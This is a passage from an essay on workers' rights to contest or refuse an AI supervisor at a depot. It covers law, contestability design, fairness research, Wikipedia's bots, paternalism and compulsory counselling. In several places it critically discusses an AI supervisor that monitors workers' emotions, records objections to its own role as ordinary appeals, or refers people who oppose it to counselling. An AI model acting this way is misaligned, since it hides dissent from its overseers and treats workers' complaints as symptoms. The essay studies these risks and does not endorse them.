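Outside Europe and California, the most ambitious text is the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a treaty that the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted on 12 June. It gives platform workers a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm them, and a review, with "appropriate human involvement", of suspensions, dismissals and unpaid earnings. It doesn't define "appropriate". The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and it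 can't come into force until a year after the second ratification.

Several of these laws also restrict how an AI may look for resentment. Haász notes that the Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, and Bot Mutiny reports that California's new package bars employers from using AI to predict employees' emotions. The AI Act already prohibits most systems that infer emotions at work from faces, voices or other biometric data. In some workplaces, it could therefore be illegal for an AI supervisor to monitor workers' messages for anger so that it can escalate before anyone complains. Asking the worker what she objects to is safer and more respectful.

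### Is there a right to refuse an AI supervisor?

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a right to refuse an AI's authority. It gives people a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, but it covers only significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and it has wide exceptions. Where an employer relies on the contract exception, the worker can get a human to intervene in a decision she contests, but the AI can still give her the next order. Even if the exception doesn't apply, the employer can comply by having a human make the significant decisions while the AI makes the rest.

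The Platform Work Directive and SB 947 help people who object to an AI's authority, as well as those who object to its decisions. If a worker thinks no machine should be able to take away her job, both laws give her that protection, however accurate the machine is. But neither law stops an AI from telling her where to stand at work. The AI Act's oversight duties fall on the companies that make and use the systems, and a worker can't invoke them to demand a different boss. The ILO convention lets platform workers leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger, but an order isn't dangerous merely because it comes from an AI.

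So the law gives people a human at certain important moments but lets employers choose who or what directs ordinary work. Huq, who found no general basis for a right to a human decision, might think this is about right. This also means the depot worker could face ordinary discipline for her refusal alone.

A few people may have a stronger claim under older laws not written for AI. In *EEOC v. Consol Energy* (2017), a US appeals court upheld a verdict for Beverly Butcher, a West Virginia coal miner who had refused to clock in with a hand scanner. Butcher believed that using it would associate him with the Mark of the Beast, a sign of allegiance to the Antichrist in the Book of Revelation. The mine could have let him type a number on a keypad, as it already did for workers with injured hands. American employers have to make reasonable adjustments for religious beliefs unless doing so would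 cause undue hardship, so someone with a sincere religious objection to obeying a machine might win a human supervisor. The depot worker hasn't mentioned religion. Unless she has such a belief, she would need the company to provide a human supervisor voluntarily or under an agreement with its workers.

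## Contestability: ways to challenge the AI and its rules

Contestability is a standing arrangement that lets people under an AI's authority challenge its decisions, rules or role, and get them changed. Employers are mostly free to choose who or what directs ordinary work, so a depot worker who objects to an AI's role would have to challenge it within the company, if she can challenge it at all.

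An AI is contestable when a worker can start a challenge herself, the company has to respond, and the response can change how the AI treats everyone. An explanation alone isn't enough. The scanner can show her that unloading was two people short and that it was her turn, but if she thinks the AI has miscounted, she may have no records to check and nobody who has to hear her. A complaints box lets her say whatever she likes, but nobody has to answer. Escalation puts her complaint in front of someone who can act on it, but only in that one case, and often only if the AI passes it on.

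### Decisions, rules and role

| What a worker challenges | What she might say | Who can change it | What she gets if she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision | "I unloaded yesterday, so it isn't my turn" | The AI or the shift manager | A new assignment and a corrected record |
| A rule | "Heavy lorries should count as two turns" | Whoever sets the AI's rules | A different rule for all 200 workers |
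| The AI's role | "A person should be assigning this work" | The company | Less authority for the AI, or none |

Most arrangements for challenging AI, including the GDPR and the newer laws on platform work and dismissals, deal mainly with decisions about one person. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) found that American proposals largely ignored individual challenges and relied on checks of whole systems, such as audits. An auditor can examine an AI's rules without speaking to anyone who lives under them. Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people are owed a fair procedure. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and calls for group rights to contest AI systems.

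Employers have a reason to allow challenges only to individual decisions, because correcting a miscounted turn is easy and leaves the system unchanged. But someone who can challenge only decisions will lose whenever the AI has correctly followed a bad rule. Suppose the depot's AI counts every unloading shift as one turn, whether the lorry holds tyres or empty crates. A worker who keeps getting the tyres can appeal every assignment, and each time the manager will confirm that it was her turn.

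### Why a hearing matters to people who lose

The psychologist Tom Tyler has spent decades studying why people accept the decisions of courts and other authorities. In his account, they care about how an authority treats them as well as what it decides. They want voice, a chance to tell their side, and neutrality, which means the authority applies the same rules to everyone and goes by the facts. They also want respect, and they want to believe the authority's motives are trustworthy.

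*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews research on procedural fairness. Litigants who think a procedure was fair are more likely to recognise the court's authority and accept its ruling. People value a hearing partly because it might change the result. But they often consider a process fairer for having had their say even if it had little influence, because being asked shows them that they belong to the community and that their view counts. Someone who loses her case can still feel this recognition. Losers are also more likely to demand reasons, and they accept specific reasons more readily than vague ones.

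But a hearing can backfire if people don't feel that someone listened. One experiment that Chen and colleagues cite found that speaking up made a process seem less fair when people had little chance of affecting the outcome. If the depot's workers learn that no challenge to the AI ever succeeds, inviting challenges may anger them more than offering no procedure at all.

An AI supervisor could be fairly neutral by applying one rule to all 200 workers, and it can be polite and let people speak. Trustworthy motives are harder to show, since Li and Bitterly found that workers doubt whether an AI manager cares about them. A worker may judge the company's motives instead, and the AI's politeness won't help much if she thinks the company bought it to avoid dealing with her.

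Tyler's findings concern perceived legitimacy. They help predict whether workers will accept the AI's authority after a hearing, but they don't show that the AI is entitled to it.

### Hearings before AI judges

Chen and colleagues tested whether a hearing still helps when the judge is a machine. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who, depending on the version, was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was understandable. In AI hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. Understandable reasoning worked like a flowchart, so John could see how much each factor had counted. The text described both human and AI judges as highly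 competent.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment used only the bail case and had 5,086 participants.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable reasoning instead of opaque | +0.31 | +0.30 |

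In the second experiment, participants rated an AI judge that offered a hearing and understandable reasoning about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

The comparison favors the AI, because a human judge who also holds a hearing and reasons clearly still has the advantage. Offsetting the AI's disadvantage in this way would help a company that replaces a dispatcher who never explained anything with an AI that does, but it gives less support to a company that could just as easily have told its dispatcher to listen.

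The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges "cannot reproduce the feeling of having your argument heard", because they compute rather than deliberate. But in Chen and colleagues' study, a hearing before the algorithm raised participants' ratings only somewhat less than one before a human, and the difference was within chance. The participants were reading about someone else's hearing, though, and a real defendant who argued their case to a computer and was jailed anyway might feel differently.

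The researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough they thought the judge was, how well it understood John, and whether he would feel he'd had a chance to speak. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap between human and AI judges, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and voice for 2%. So Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap could shrink as people see algorithms perform better. The percentages depend on strong assumptions that the experiment couldn't test, and even if they are right, nearly 30% of the gap remains unexplained. Some participants may have thought that a machine shouldn't be judging anyone.

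A newer study gives reason for caution about judging a procedure by how fair people think it is. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, some of whom read about a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. Overall, this review closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions even when the human barely looked at the case, though among Black liberals the gap only narrowed. The researchers warn that token review could make a flawed system look legitimate, which they call "human-washing". If the depot added a reviewer and then surveyed its workers about fairness, good results would be little evidence that the reviewer was doing anything.

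### Following a challenge through

Alfrink (2024) devotes a chapter of a Delft doctoral thesis to making AI contestable by design. It helps to plan for challenges from the start, because an appeal form is little use if the system kept no record of why it sent people where it did. The case of the worker who keeps getting the tyres shows what else the depot would need.

Before a depot worker can challenge her assignment, she has to know that the AI chose it, that she can challenge both the choice and the rule behind it, and that the company won't hold a challenge against her. Kaminski and Urban warn that people can't challenge an AI meaningfully if the organisation handles notice and transparency badly. The depot could explain the challenge procedure before a worker's first shift and link to it under every order on the scanner.

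Next, she needs reasons that she can dispute. "Assigned to improve flow" is too vague to argue with. If the AI tells her "Unloading is two people short, and you have had fewer turns this month than anyone else on shift", she can check both facts, provided she can see the rota. She also learns that the AI counts turns and ignores weight, which is what she objects to.

A worker should be able to submit a challenge during her shift, in a language she speaks well, without going through the AI. A colleague or union representative should also be able to submit it for her. The form should let her object to a rule or to having an AI assign her work, not only to a particular assignment.

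A person or panel with the power to change the rule then has to decide, and the shift manager probably doesn't have that power. Changing how turns count would give some of the worker's colleagues more unloading, which is a good reason to include elected workers on the panel. A manager who decides alone might satisfy her at the expense of people he never consulted.

The company also needs a deadline for answering challenges and a rule about what happens in the meantime. Kaminski and Urban compare several dispute systems, including the American schemes for credit card charges and online copyright claims. These two schemes put the burden of waiting on different people. A customer who properly disputes a charge can hold back that amount while the card company investigates. But when a copyright holder complains about a video, the website usually removes it, and the person who posted it has to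 ask for it back. The depot's workers are more like the person who posted the video, because they generally have to do the job while they wait. The company loses nothing by answering slowly unless it sets a penalty for itself. It could promise to answer challenges to an assignment within three days, for instance, and credit the worker with an extra turn if it misses the deadline.

If she wins, the remedy should fit what she challenged. Her complaint is about how turns are counted, so it calls for a new way of counting them for everybody, and perhaps some credit for heavy shifts already worked. Sending her to a different lorry would settle only a complaint about one assignment. If she loses, she should get an answer that addresses her argument.

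Finally, repeated complaints should reach the people who set the rules. As Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out, a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system and save money in the long run. Failed challenges can be informative too. Suppose 30 workers appeal against heavy assignments in a month, and the manager rejects 28 of the appeals because the AI followed its rule. So many people losing on the same ground is good evidence that the rule needs another look, even if the AI applied it correctly each time. The depot could review any rule that, say, ten workers challenge in a month, whether they win or lose, and publish the result.

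### Patterns that one worker can't see

People who work under an AI often want to challenge more than a single order. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers. The AI acted as a manager for five of them (two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst), meaning that they were expected to do whatever it proposed. The recruiting director's system only made recommendations, but he said that choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

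One crew member noticed that of three people who started at 4:30, the same one was always assigned to the bar. He suspected the system was rewarding speed but had no way to find out. No single assignment was obviously wrong, so explaining any one of them wouldn't have resolved his suspicion. Lee and colleagues conclude that workers managed by AI need to see how the system distributes work over time and be able to challenge recurring patterns together.

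These workers had also lost an informal way to contest decisions. They used to ask managers and colleagues about assignments and negotiate exceptions, but the crew member said people now interacted much less. He and his colleagues followed the system for a while after someone came to check on them, then went back to doing as they liked. The supply chain analyst complained that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else". The complaint was reasonable, but people with no accepted way to object to a rota will often disregard it.

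Five interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the recruiting director's job is very different from loading-bay work. But a worker may be unable to prove a pattern on her own. Suppose 30% of unloading shifts at the depot involve heavy freight and the AI allocates them at random. Over 20 unloading shifts, a worker should get about six heavy ones. If she gets 12, she will reasonably suspect a problem, because the chance of any given worker getting 12 or more is only about 0.5%. But among 200 workers, on average one will get that many by chance.

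To tell bad luck from unfair treatment, someone has to compare a worker's figures with everyone else's and see whether her bad run continues. The chance of the same worker having two such runs in a row is roughly 1 in 38,000. The company has those figures and she doesn't, so it should either publish them without names or give them to someone who represents the workers.

### How Wikipedia's editors limited ClueBot

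Wikipedia contributors could challenge the decisions, rules and role of ClueBot, a bot that reverses edits it classes as vandalism, and they changed how it worked. Ostern, Kowalkiewicz and colleagues studied the case in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, where co-author Jason Thatcher works, they analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders during the bot's approval process in 2010. Thatcher says many people are uncomfortable when software suddenly has "the authority to say yes or no" to their work as human experts.

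Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) records how people reacted when the bot wrongly flagged their edits during a trial that November. One contributor asked what a notice of "possible vandalism" meant. A developer replied that the bot had made a mistake, apparently because it didn't recognise web colour codes, and promised a fix. Another contributor complained that the warning was harsh and didn't make clear that people could undo what the bot had done. They also worried that if they tried again, the bot would increasingly treat them as a vandal. This contributor had a right to reverse the bot's decision but didn't know about it and was afraid to use it.

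Contributors couldn't alter ClueBot themselves, so they took their objections to Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, a committee of trusted members that Wikipedia describes as overseeing requests to run bots. The committee went back to the developers, who adjusted the bot. This process, which Thatcher calls a "bot-human-bot negotiation", gave ClueBot its limits and its appeals procedure. According to Thatcher and his co-authors, error rates fell over time and people got better ways to review the bot's work.

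Such a negotiation can be about a single setting, such as the share of good edits that a Wikipedia bot may mistake for vandalism. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism when this limit was 0.25%, and about 40% after its operators lowered it to 0.1%. For every 10,000 good edits, the change meant that the bot would wrongly reverse at most 10 instead of 25. For every 1,000 acts of vandalism, it left about 150 more for humans to find. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to insult an honest contributor than to leave vandalism up for a while, which no calculation can settle. The people affected by both kinds of error are well placed to judge, but appealing a single reversal would never give them the chance.

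Wikipedia editors seem to care about the rules that bots enforce. HackerNoon's *The Role of Bots in Enhancing Wikipedia's Cooperation and Stability* reports that editors dealing with bots that police the site mostly criticise the legitimacy of the norms, rather than the penalties.

Wikipedia could do without ClueBot. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) examined four periods in 2011 when the bot stopped working for days or weeks. Bad edits took almost twice as long to reverse, but other bots and human editors eventually dealt with them. An organisation that can manage without its AI is in a much stronger position to limit the AI's powers.

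ClueBot's critics were volunteers who could leave without losing pay, and they argued in public before a committee that took their objections to the developers. Few workplaces offer these conditions. *Open algorithmic systems* contrasts Wikipedia's bots with those of most platforms, which develop their systems in-house with few measures for public accountability. It is also hard to know how much the objections improved ClueBot, since developers usually fix errors in new software anyway.

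Some people may resist an AI without using formal channels, so an organisation that counts only formal challenges could miss a good deal of resentment. *Psychological Reactance to the Algorithmic Management of Online Expressions* examined 2.89 million contributors to Wikipedia's articles on American politics between 2001 and April 2010. Contributors' writing tended to become more politically slanted when bots moderated content in an area they followed, and the shift tended to be larger with repeated moderation. The data can't rule out other causes, such as disputes that attracted both bots and slanted writing.

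### People who object to any AI authority

Contestability offers less to someone who objects to the AI's authority itself. The depot worker can get better orders by challenging decisions and rules, but the orders will still come from the AI. To get what she wants, she has to challenge the AI's role, and she may well lose. A panel of managers and elected workers could hear her out, agree that her complaint is reasonable, and still keep the AI in charge because most of her colleagues prefer it to the old dispatcher. Tyler's findings suggest that she would take this better than being ignored.

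An earlier Wikipedia dispute suggests a remedy for people in her position. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) describes HagermanBot, which began adding signatures to unsigned comments in December 2006. A member of the Bot Approvals Group had approved it in about a day, and no other editors joined the discussion. Signing comments was already the custom, and editors sometimes added missing signatures for each other. But some editors objected strongly when a bot did this to everyone immediately, and the argument grew into one about rights and responsibilities. The compromise let people opt out, and one administrator summed up the thinking as "bots ought to be better behaved than people".

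The editors may have objected to constant enforcement rather than to machines as such. Geiger emphasises that a custom people enforced now and then became something different when a bot enforced it every time. The opt-out worked for either complaint, because it removed objectors from the bot's authority without requiring them to persuade everyone else. It also did little harm, since an unsigned comment is a small nuisance. ClueBot couldn't offer an opt-out, because vandals would use it. The depot falls somewhere in between, since objectors could take their orders from the shift manager and still do their share of the unloading.

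### Absorbing protest

A company could also use contestability to weaken protest. If it encourages workers to appeal individual shift assignments, answers them quickly and corrects the errors, the AI gets more accurate and the workers have less to complain about. Then, when someone asks why an AI is in charge at all, the company can point to the appeals procedure. Much of this is good for the workers, and a protest that wins fairer shifts ought to die down. But it becomes a problem if the company uses its success in handling these appeals to avoid ever considering whether an AI should be in charge.

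Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design an AI to seem fairer than it is, with long hearings that never affect the outcome or soothing but false explanations. Their later work on token human review suggests that the public might not notice.

The AI can make this worse by recording people's objections to its authority as appeals against individual assignments. It should count challenges to its role separately and report the total, even if they all fail.

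Workers can judge the arrangement partly by its results. If the company has upheld hundreds of appeals in two years without changing a rule, it is probably using the procedure to correct errors and little else. Workers should also ask whether the company could still take the AI's authority away. If the company has dismissed its last dispatcher and nobody else knows how to run the floor, it can hold yearly hearings on the AI's role but won't be able to act on the outcome.

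## Referring the person to training or counselling, and the risk of paternalism

A worker who challenges the AI's role is asking the company to change that role. The company may instead send her on a course or to a counsellor, or let the AI do so, in the hope that she comes back willing to take the AI's orders. AI supervisors already make referrals of a sort. Luna, for example, arranged extra training for an employee at Andon Market who kept arriving late. But the depot worker does her job well and has said why she won't follow this order, so it is less obvious what a referral would be for.

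### Three kinds of referral

The mildest kind of referral is to information about how the system works, such as how the AI counts turns, what it records about the worker and how she can challenge it. Whoever refers her assumes only that there is something she doesn't know.

A programme to reduce aversion to AI is different, because it is meant to change her attitude. The company might show her the AI outperforming a human dispatcher, or tell her how many of her colleagues like it. The programme works if she minds the AI less afterwards, whether or not she has learned anything.

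Counselling or treatment deals with a worker's mental health or personal troubles. Many American employers pay for an employee assistance programme (EAP), a confidential service that helps staff with such problems. An employer that sends a worker there because she objected assumes that something is wrong with her.

A course titled "Working with AI" could teach workers about the rota or try to make them like the AI. What the company measures at the end helps show which. Questions about how the AI counts turns on the rota test what a worker knows, while questions about how much she trusts the AI test her attitude. A worker who gets every fact right but still objects would fail the attitude test.

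### What training changes

Explaining how an algorithm works seems to do little to make people use it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, based on facts such as the temperature and the time of day. Of these, 180 first had to choose whether to rely on a statistical model or on themselves. Some of them had seen graphs of how each fact affected the model's predictions. The model was chosen by 63.9% of those who had seen the graphs and 60.2% of those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

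Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the graphs, and Bohlen and colleagues suggest that some participants may have looked at them without thinking them through. Still, a company with only an afternoon would probably reduce aversion more by giving workers some control than by giving them a lecture.

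Better teaching can also make people trust AI less. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested LLMimic, a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. The 141 people who took it reported more knowledge of AI than the 133 people in a control group, averaging 55.2 and 51.4 respectively (effect size about 0.58). But trust in AI fell in both groups, possibly because both lessons discussed the limitations of AI. That is good if people trusted AI too much before, but it isn't what a company would want if its goal was obedience.

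Attempts to reduce aversion to algorithms work a little on average. *Interaction Context is Key*, a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found an overall effect of 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who has had such an intervention will be less averse than someone who hasn't about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Changing the setting in which people met the algorithm had a larger effect (0.55) than interventions that focused on the people or on the algorithm. This weakens the case for a referral, which tries to change the person and leaves the setting as it is.

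Experience may not help either. In the conference poster *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) reported that prior experience reduced people's trust in decision aids. They also found no significant benefit from letting people customise the aids, which conflicts with the evidence for partial control.

Nobody seems to know how long any of these effects last. Bohlen and colleagues' participants had a single session of about 20 minutes. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes courses designed to make students more resistant to misleading AI output. By the end, students seemed to trust AI where they had checked its competence and to verify its answers when more was at stake, but the evidence is their teacher's informal observations. The paper calls for a randomised trial that measures behaviour after a delay, and notes that similar training against misinformation weakens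 after about 13 days without a refresher. If a course at the depot wore off as quickly, the company would have to repeat it about twice a month.

Nor did any of these experiments test whether training makes people accept that an AI is entitled to give them orders.

### Paternalism and control

It is tempting to call any compulsory referral paternalistic, but that is sometimes too generous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that one party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something if:

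1. it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. she hasn't consented to it; and
3. the first party does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

A leaflet about the rota doesn't meet the first condition, because the worker can throw it away. A counselling session she asks for doesn't meet the second. If the company makes her see a counsellor purely because it thinks she is unhappy, that meets all three.

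Suppose instead that the company sends her on a course because it wants its lorries unloaded without arguments. This is control rather than paternalism, because the company is interfering with her without her consent for its own benefit, even if the invitation is full of concern for her wellbeing. Its response to the results would help to reveal this motive. It wants compliance if it would be dissatisfied with her coming back happier but just as unwilling to take orders from the AI, and would do nothing more for her if she came back obedient but miserable.

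Control isn't always wrong. An employer can order a worker to take forklift training to protect everyone else in the building, without claiming that it's for her own good. But the employer has to show that it has the right to require the training and that the requirement is fair. If it presents the training as care for the worker, it avoids having to show either, and she looks ungrateful or in denial if she refuses.

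Motives are often mixed. Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strong in the third condition, since someone may interfere partly for the sake of other people. A shift manager may want both to calm a worker and to get the lorry out faster. He should then be able to defend the referral without citing his concern for the worker.

The main theories of justified paternalism give little support to a compulsory referral, even when the company cares only about the worker's good. A soft paternalist allows interference only to make sure that someone is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him because he doesn't speak their language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wants to. At the depot, this might justify one compulsory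 briefing on how the AI works. If the worker still objects after learning the facts, the company has no further reason to interfere on this view.

A weak paternalist would correct people's mistakes about how to achieve their ends, but not the ends themselves. If the worker wants a fair share of the heavy work and wrongly thinks the AI gives her more than that, she has made that sort of mistake. But if she thinks it degrading to take orders from a machine, her objection comes from her values, and only a strong paternalist, who is willing to override people's values, could justify a programme to change her mind.

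Another approach is to consider what interference people would agree to in advance if they had suitable knowledge and motives. In his entry, Dworkin suggests that we might all agree to a brief intervention in case we became suicidal, because we know that depression can distort our judgment. Workers seem unlikely to agree to compulsory courses for anyone who dislikes the boss.

### The argument for referral

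Someone who still thinks that the AI should refer the depot worker could argue as follows:

1. Her objection rests on a bias against AI.
2. The bias harms her or other people.
3. A course or a counsellor would correct the bias.
4. The AI is well placed to recommend one.

If all this is true, the AI has a good reason to suggest a referral, but requiring one would need further justification.

Her objection might rest on a bias even if she sincerely denies it, because people don't always know what moves them. She may talk about accountability when she mostly feels uneasy about being addressed by a machine. But her reason can be good whatever led her to it, and if nobody at the company answers for the AI's orders, her unease doesn't change that. Before the company calls her biased, it should be able to name a false belief that she holds. If she believes that the AI always sends the same people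 to unload, the company can use the rota to correct her. If it can't find a false belief, then by "bias" it just means that she disagrees with it about who should direct her.

The harm in the second premise can be real. Somebody else has to unload while she stays at sorting, and a worker who spends every shift furious at her scanner is probably unhappy. But the company shouldn't count harms it causes. If it docks her pay for objecting, it can't then cite her lost pay as a reason to treat her. The shift manager could also end her colleagues' extra work by giving her the same turns as everyone else, without her having to change her mind about AI.

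The experiments also give little reason to think that a course would correct the bias, if she had one. Even a programme that reliably raised people's confidence in an AI would not address her objection, because she already accepts that it assigns work well. A counsellor might help her live with an arrangement she dislikes, which could be worth a lot to her if she wants it, but that is different from correcting an error.

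The last premise is partly true, because the AI deals with every worker on every shift and might notice that someone is struggling before a busy manager does. However, if it treated opposition to itself as a reason for a referral, it would be judging a dispute in which it was involved. It also knows her only through a scanner, so it can see that she has slowed down but not that her father is in hospital. And if it suggests counselling just after she has refused to obey it, she will probably take the suggestion as an insult, however gentle the wording.

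### How many referrals would be mistaken

Even an impartial AI with fairly good judgment could refer mostly the wrong people if few of those who object to its authority need help. Suppose 100 workers across the company's depots object, and 10 of them would benefit from counselling. If the AI correctly identifies 80% of those who would benefit and 80% of those who wouldn't, it will refer 8 people who would benefit and 18 who wouldn't.

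It correctly flags 80% of the 10, which is 8 people. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other 90, which is 18 people. That makes 26 referrals, of which

18 ÷ 26 ≈ 69%

are mistaken.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Would benefit, out of 100 | AI is right | Correct referrals | Mistaken referrals | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 18 | 69% |
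| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 19.6 | 92% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.9 | 4.9 | 72% |
| 30 | 80% | 24 | 14 | 37% |

If only 2 in 100 people who object to an AI supervisor would benefit from counselling, most referrals are mistaken even when the AI is right 95% of the time. The company doesn't know the real proportion, because nobody has counted.

The AI's judgment is still useful. In the first case, an objector picked at random has a 10% chance of benefiting, while one the AI has flagged has a 31% chance. That might justify a private offer of help, which would only briefly irritate someone who doesn't need it. A compulsory referral would do that person more harm, taking away some of her privacy and perhaps damaging her reputation at work. With 8 correct referrals to 18 mistaken ones, compulsory referral would do more good than harm overall only if the average benefit of a correct referral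 were more than 2.25 times the average harm of a mistaken one.

The AI also misses 2 of the 10 people who would benefit. Suggesting help more often would find more of them, but it would also wrongly flag more of the others. The company can avoid this trade-off by telling everyone at the depot about the counselling service. Then the people the AI would have missed also hear about it, and nobody has to learn that a machine singled them out.

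### Treating a complaint as a symptom

The worker said that a machine shouldn't be directing her, and the company responded by booking her an appointment. If the referral was a mistake, the company wasted her afternoon. It also treated what she said as a sign of her condition, which Strawson would call taking the objective attitude towards her.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a closely related wrong called testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker's word less credit than it deserves. One of her examples is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose white jurors won't believe his evidence. At the depot, a manager might assume that a 58-year-old woman who objects to the AI is afraid of technology, although he would have listened to the same objection from a 25-year-old. He then doubts her word about her own reasons, which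 she knows better than he does.

Fricker's idea applies less clearly if the AI treats every objector this way, because there may then be no prejudice against a particular group. But the workers are still harmed in a similar way, since the company doubts what they say just because they objected to the AI.

The Soviet Union is the most notorious example of authorities treating disagreement as illness. Robert van Voren, who has campaigned against the political abuse of psychiatry for decades, writes that a small group of leading psychiatrists caused thousands of dissenters to be forcibly hospitalised. He explains in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021) that their main diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia". According to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, patients with this supposed illness often showed only indirect signs of it and minor changes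 in personality. The concept was broad enough for psychiatrists to declare critics of the political system legally incompetent.

The diagnosis appealed to the government. As van Voren (2016) points out in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*, officials don't have to respond to someone's convictions if those convictions are the product of mental illness, and they can go on claiming that everyone supports the government. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said of people who might call for opposition to Communism that "clearly the mental state of such people is not normal".

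Van Voren believes that the leaders knew what they were doing, but that most of the psychiatrists involved, who had no contact with psychiatry abroad, truly thought that opponents of the regime were ill and needed treatment. So the sincerity of the people who make referrals is not much of a safeguard. Staff who have learned that aversion to AI is a bias may send objectors on courses in the sincere belief that this will help them.

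Some of van Voren's other cases are closer to workplace complaints. In China, people who travelled to Beijing to complain about local officials have ended up in psychiatric hospitals without a hearing. The Dutch defence ministry faked psychiatric diagnoses of a social worker it wanted to silence.

But a course on AI is far milder than any of this. Soviet hospitals could hold dissenters indefinitely and subjected them to what van Voren calls torturous treatment, while the depot worker goes home at the end of her shift and can resign. Van Voren also concludes that only countries with a totalitarian outlook have used psychiatry against dissent systematically. The comparison supports the narrower point that once those in charge have attributed an objection to something wrong with the objector, they no longer feel obliged to answer it, which can happen in a well-meaning company too.

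A company may still offer help to someone who complains. A worker may be right about the AI and also be sleeping badly, and she is entitled to an answer to her complaint as well as some support.

### When employers order counselling

Human employers also send people to counsellors, but American law limits their power to do so. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts medical examinations of employees, whether or not they have a disability. An examination must be "job-related and consistent with business necessity", according to *Questions and Answers* from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that brings cases under the act. In general, the employer needs objective evidence that a medical condition will stop the employee from doing an essential part of her job or make her a direct threat.

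In *Kroll v. White Lake Ambulance Authority*, the court had to decide whether compulsory counselling can count as a medical examination. Kroll was an ambulance technician who had become involved with a colleague. Her co-workers were worried about her, and somebody complained that she had screamed at a man over the phone while driving a patient with the siren on. The director told her she had to get counselling to keep her job. She refused, left the meeting and never went back to work.

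In August 2012, a federal appeals court decided that a jury could reasonably find the counselling to be a medical examination. Petesch and Chichester, in *Federal Appellate Court Holds that Requiring an Employee to Undergo Psychological Counseling*, explain that the court relied mainly on the facts that a psychologist would have conducted and interpreted the sessions, and that they were likely to reveal any mental-health problem the employee had. The employer's intentions didn't settle the matter. One judge disagreed, arguing that "compelled counseling does not compel a medical examination" (quoted in Ohio Employer Law Blog, 2012).

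Justia's *Kroll v. White Lake Ambulance Auth* (2012) notes that the employer could still win by showing that the counselling was job-related and necessary. Justia's *Kroll v. White Lake Ambulance Auth* (2014) reports that a lower court accepted that it was, but the appeals court overturned this ruling too because the facts were in dispute. According to Quimbee's *Kroll v. White Lake Ambulance Authority*, the director had consulted no medical or psychological professional and said the counselling was for Kroll's immoral personal behaviour. Neither appeal decided whether the employer had broken the law.

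A company that ordered the depot worker to see a psychologist would have a weaker case than Kroll's employer, the ambulance service, which could at least cite a risk to patients. The depot worker turned down a fair assignment and gave her reason, and neither is evidence of a medical condition.

A later case is closer to hers because the referral followed a complaint. The EEOC sued the grocery chain Weis Markets over its treatment of a Pennsylvania employee who had reported a supervisor for sexual harassment. According to HR Dive, the agency alleged that managers told her that co-workers had accused her of creating a "hostile work environment", and made an EAP referral a condition of keeping her job. Shawe Rosenthal's *Employers*, a law firm's overview, adds that she would have had to release medical information to the company. She refused, and the company suspended and then dismissed her.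 EEOC (2024) reports that Weis paid $75,000 to settle the case before the court made any findings, and agreed to write a policy on EAP referrals.

The law is less clear about milder referrals. Shawe Rosenthal sees no problem with compulsory anger or stress management, as long as it isn't health-related and the employer hasn't already raised health concerns with the employee. Petesch and Chichester warn that even recommending anger management might need to pass the ADA's tests. A course that teaches people about AI, or tries to make them like it, doesn't ask about anyone's health, so these rules probably wouldn't apply to it. An American employer may therefore have more freedom to try to change a worker's attitude to AI than to ask about her mood.

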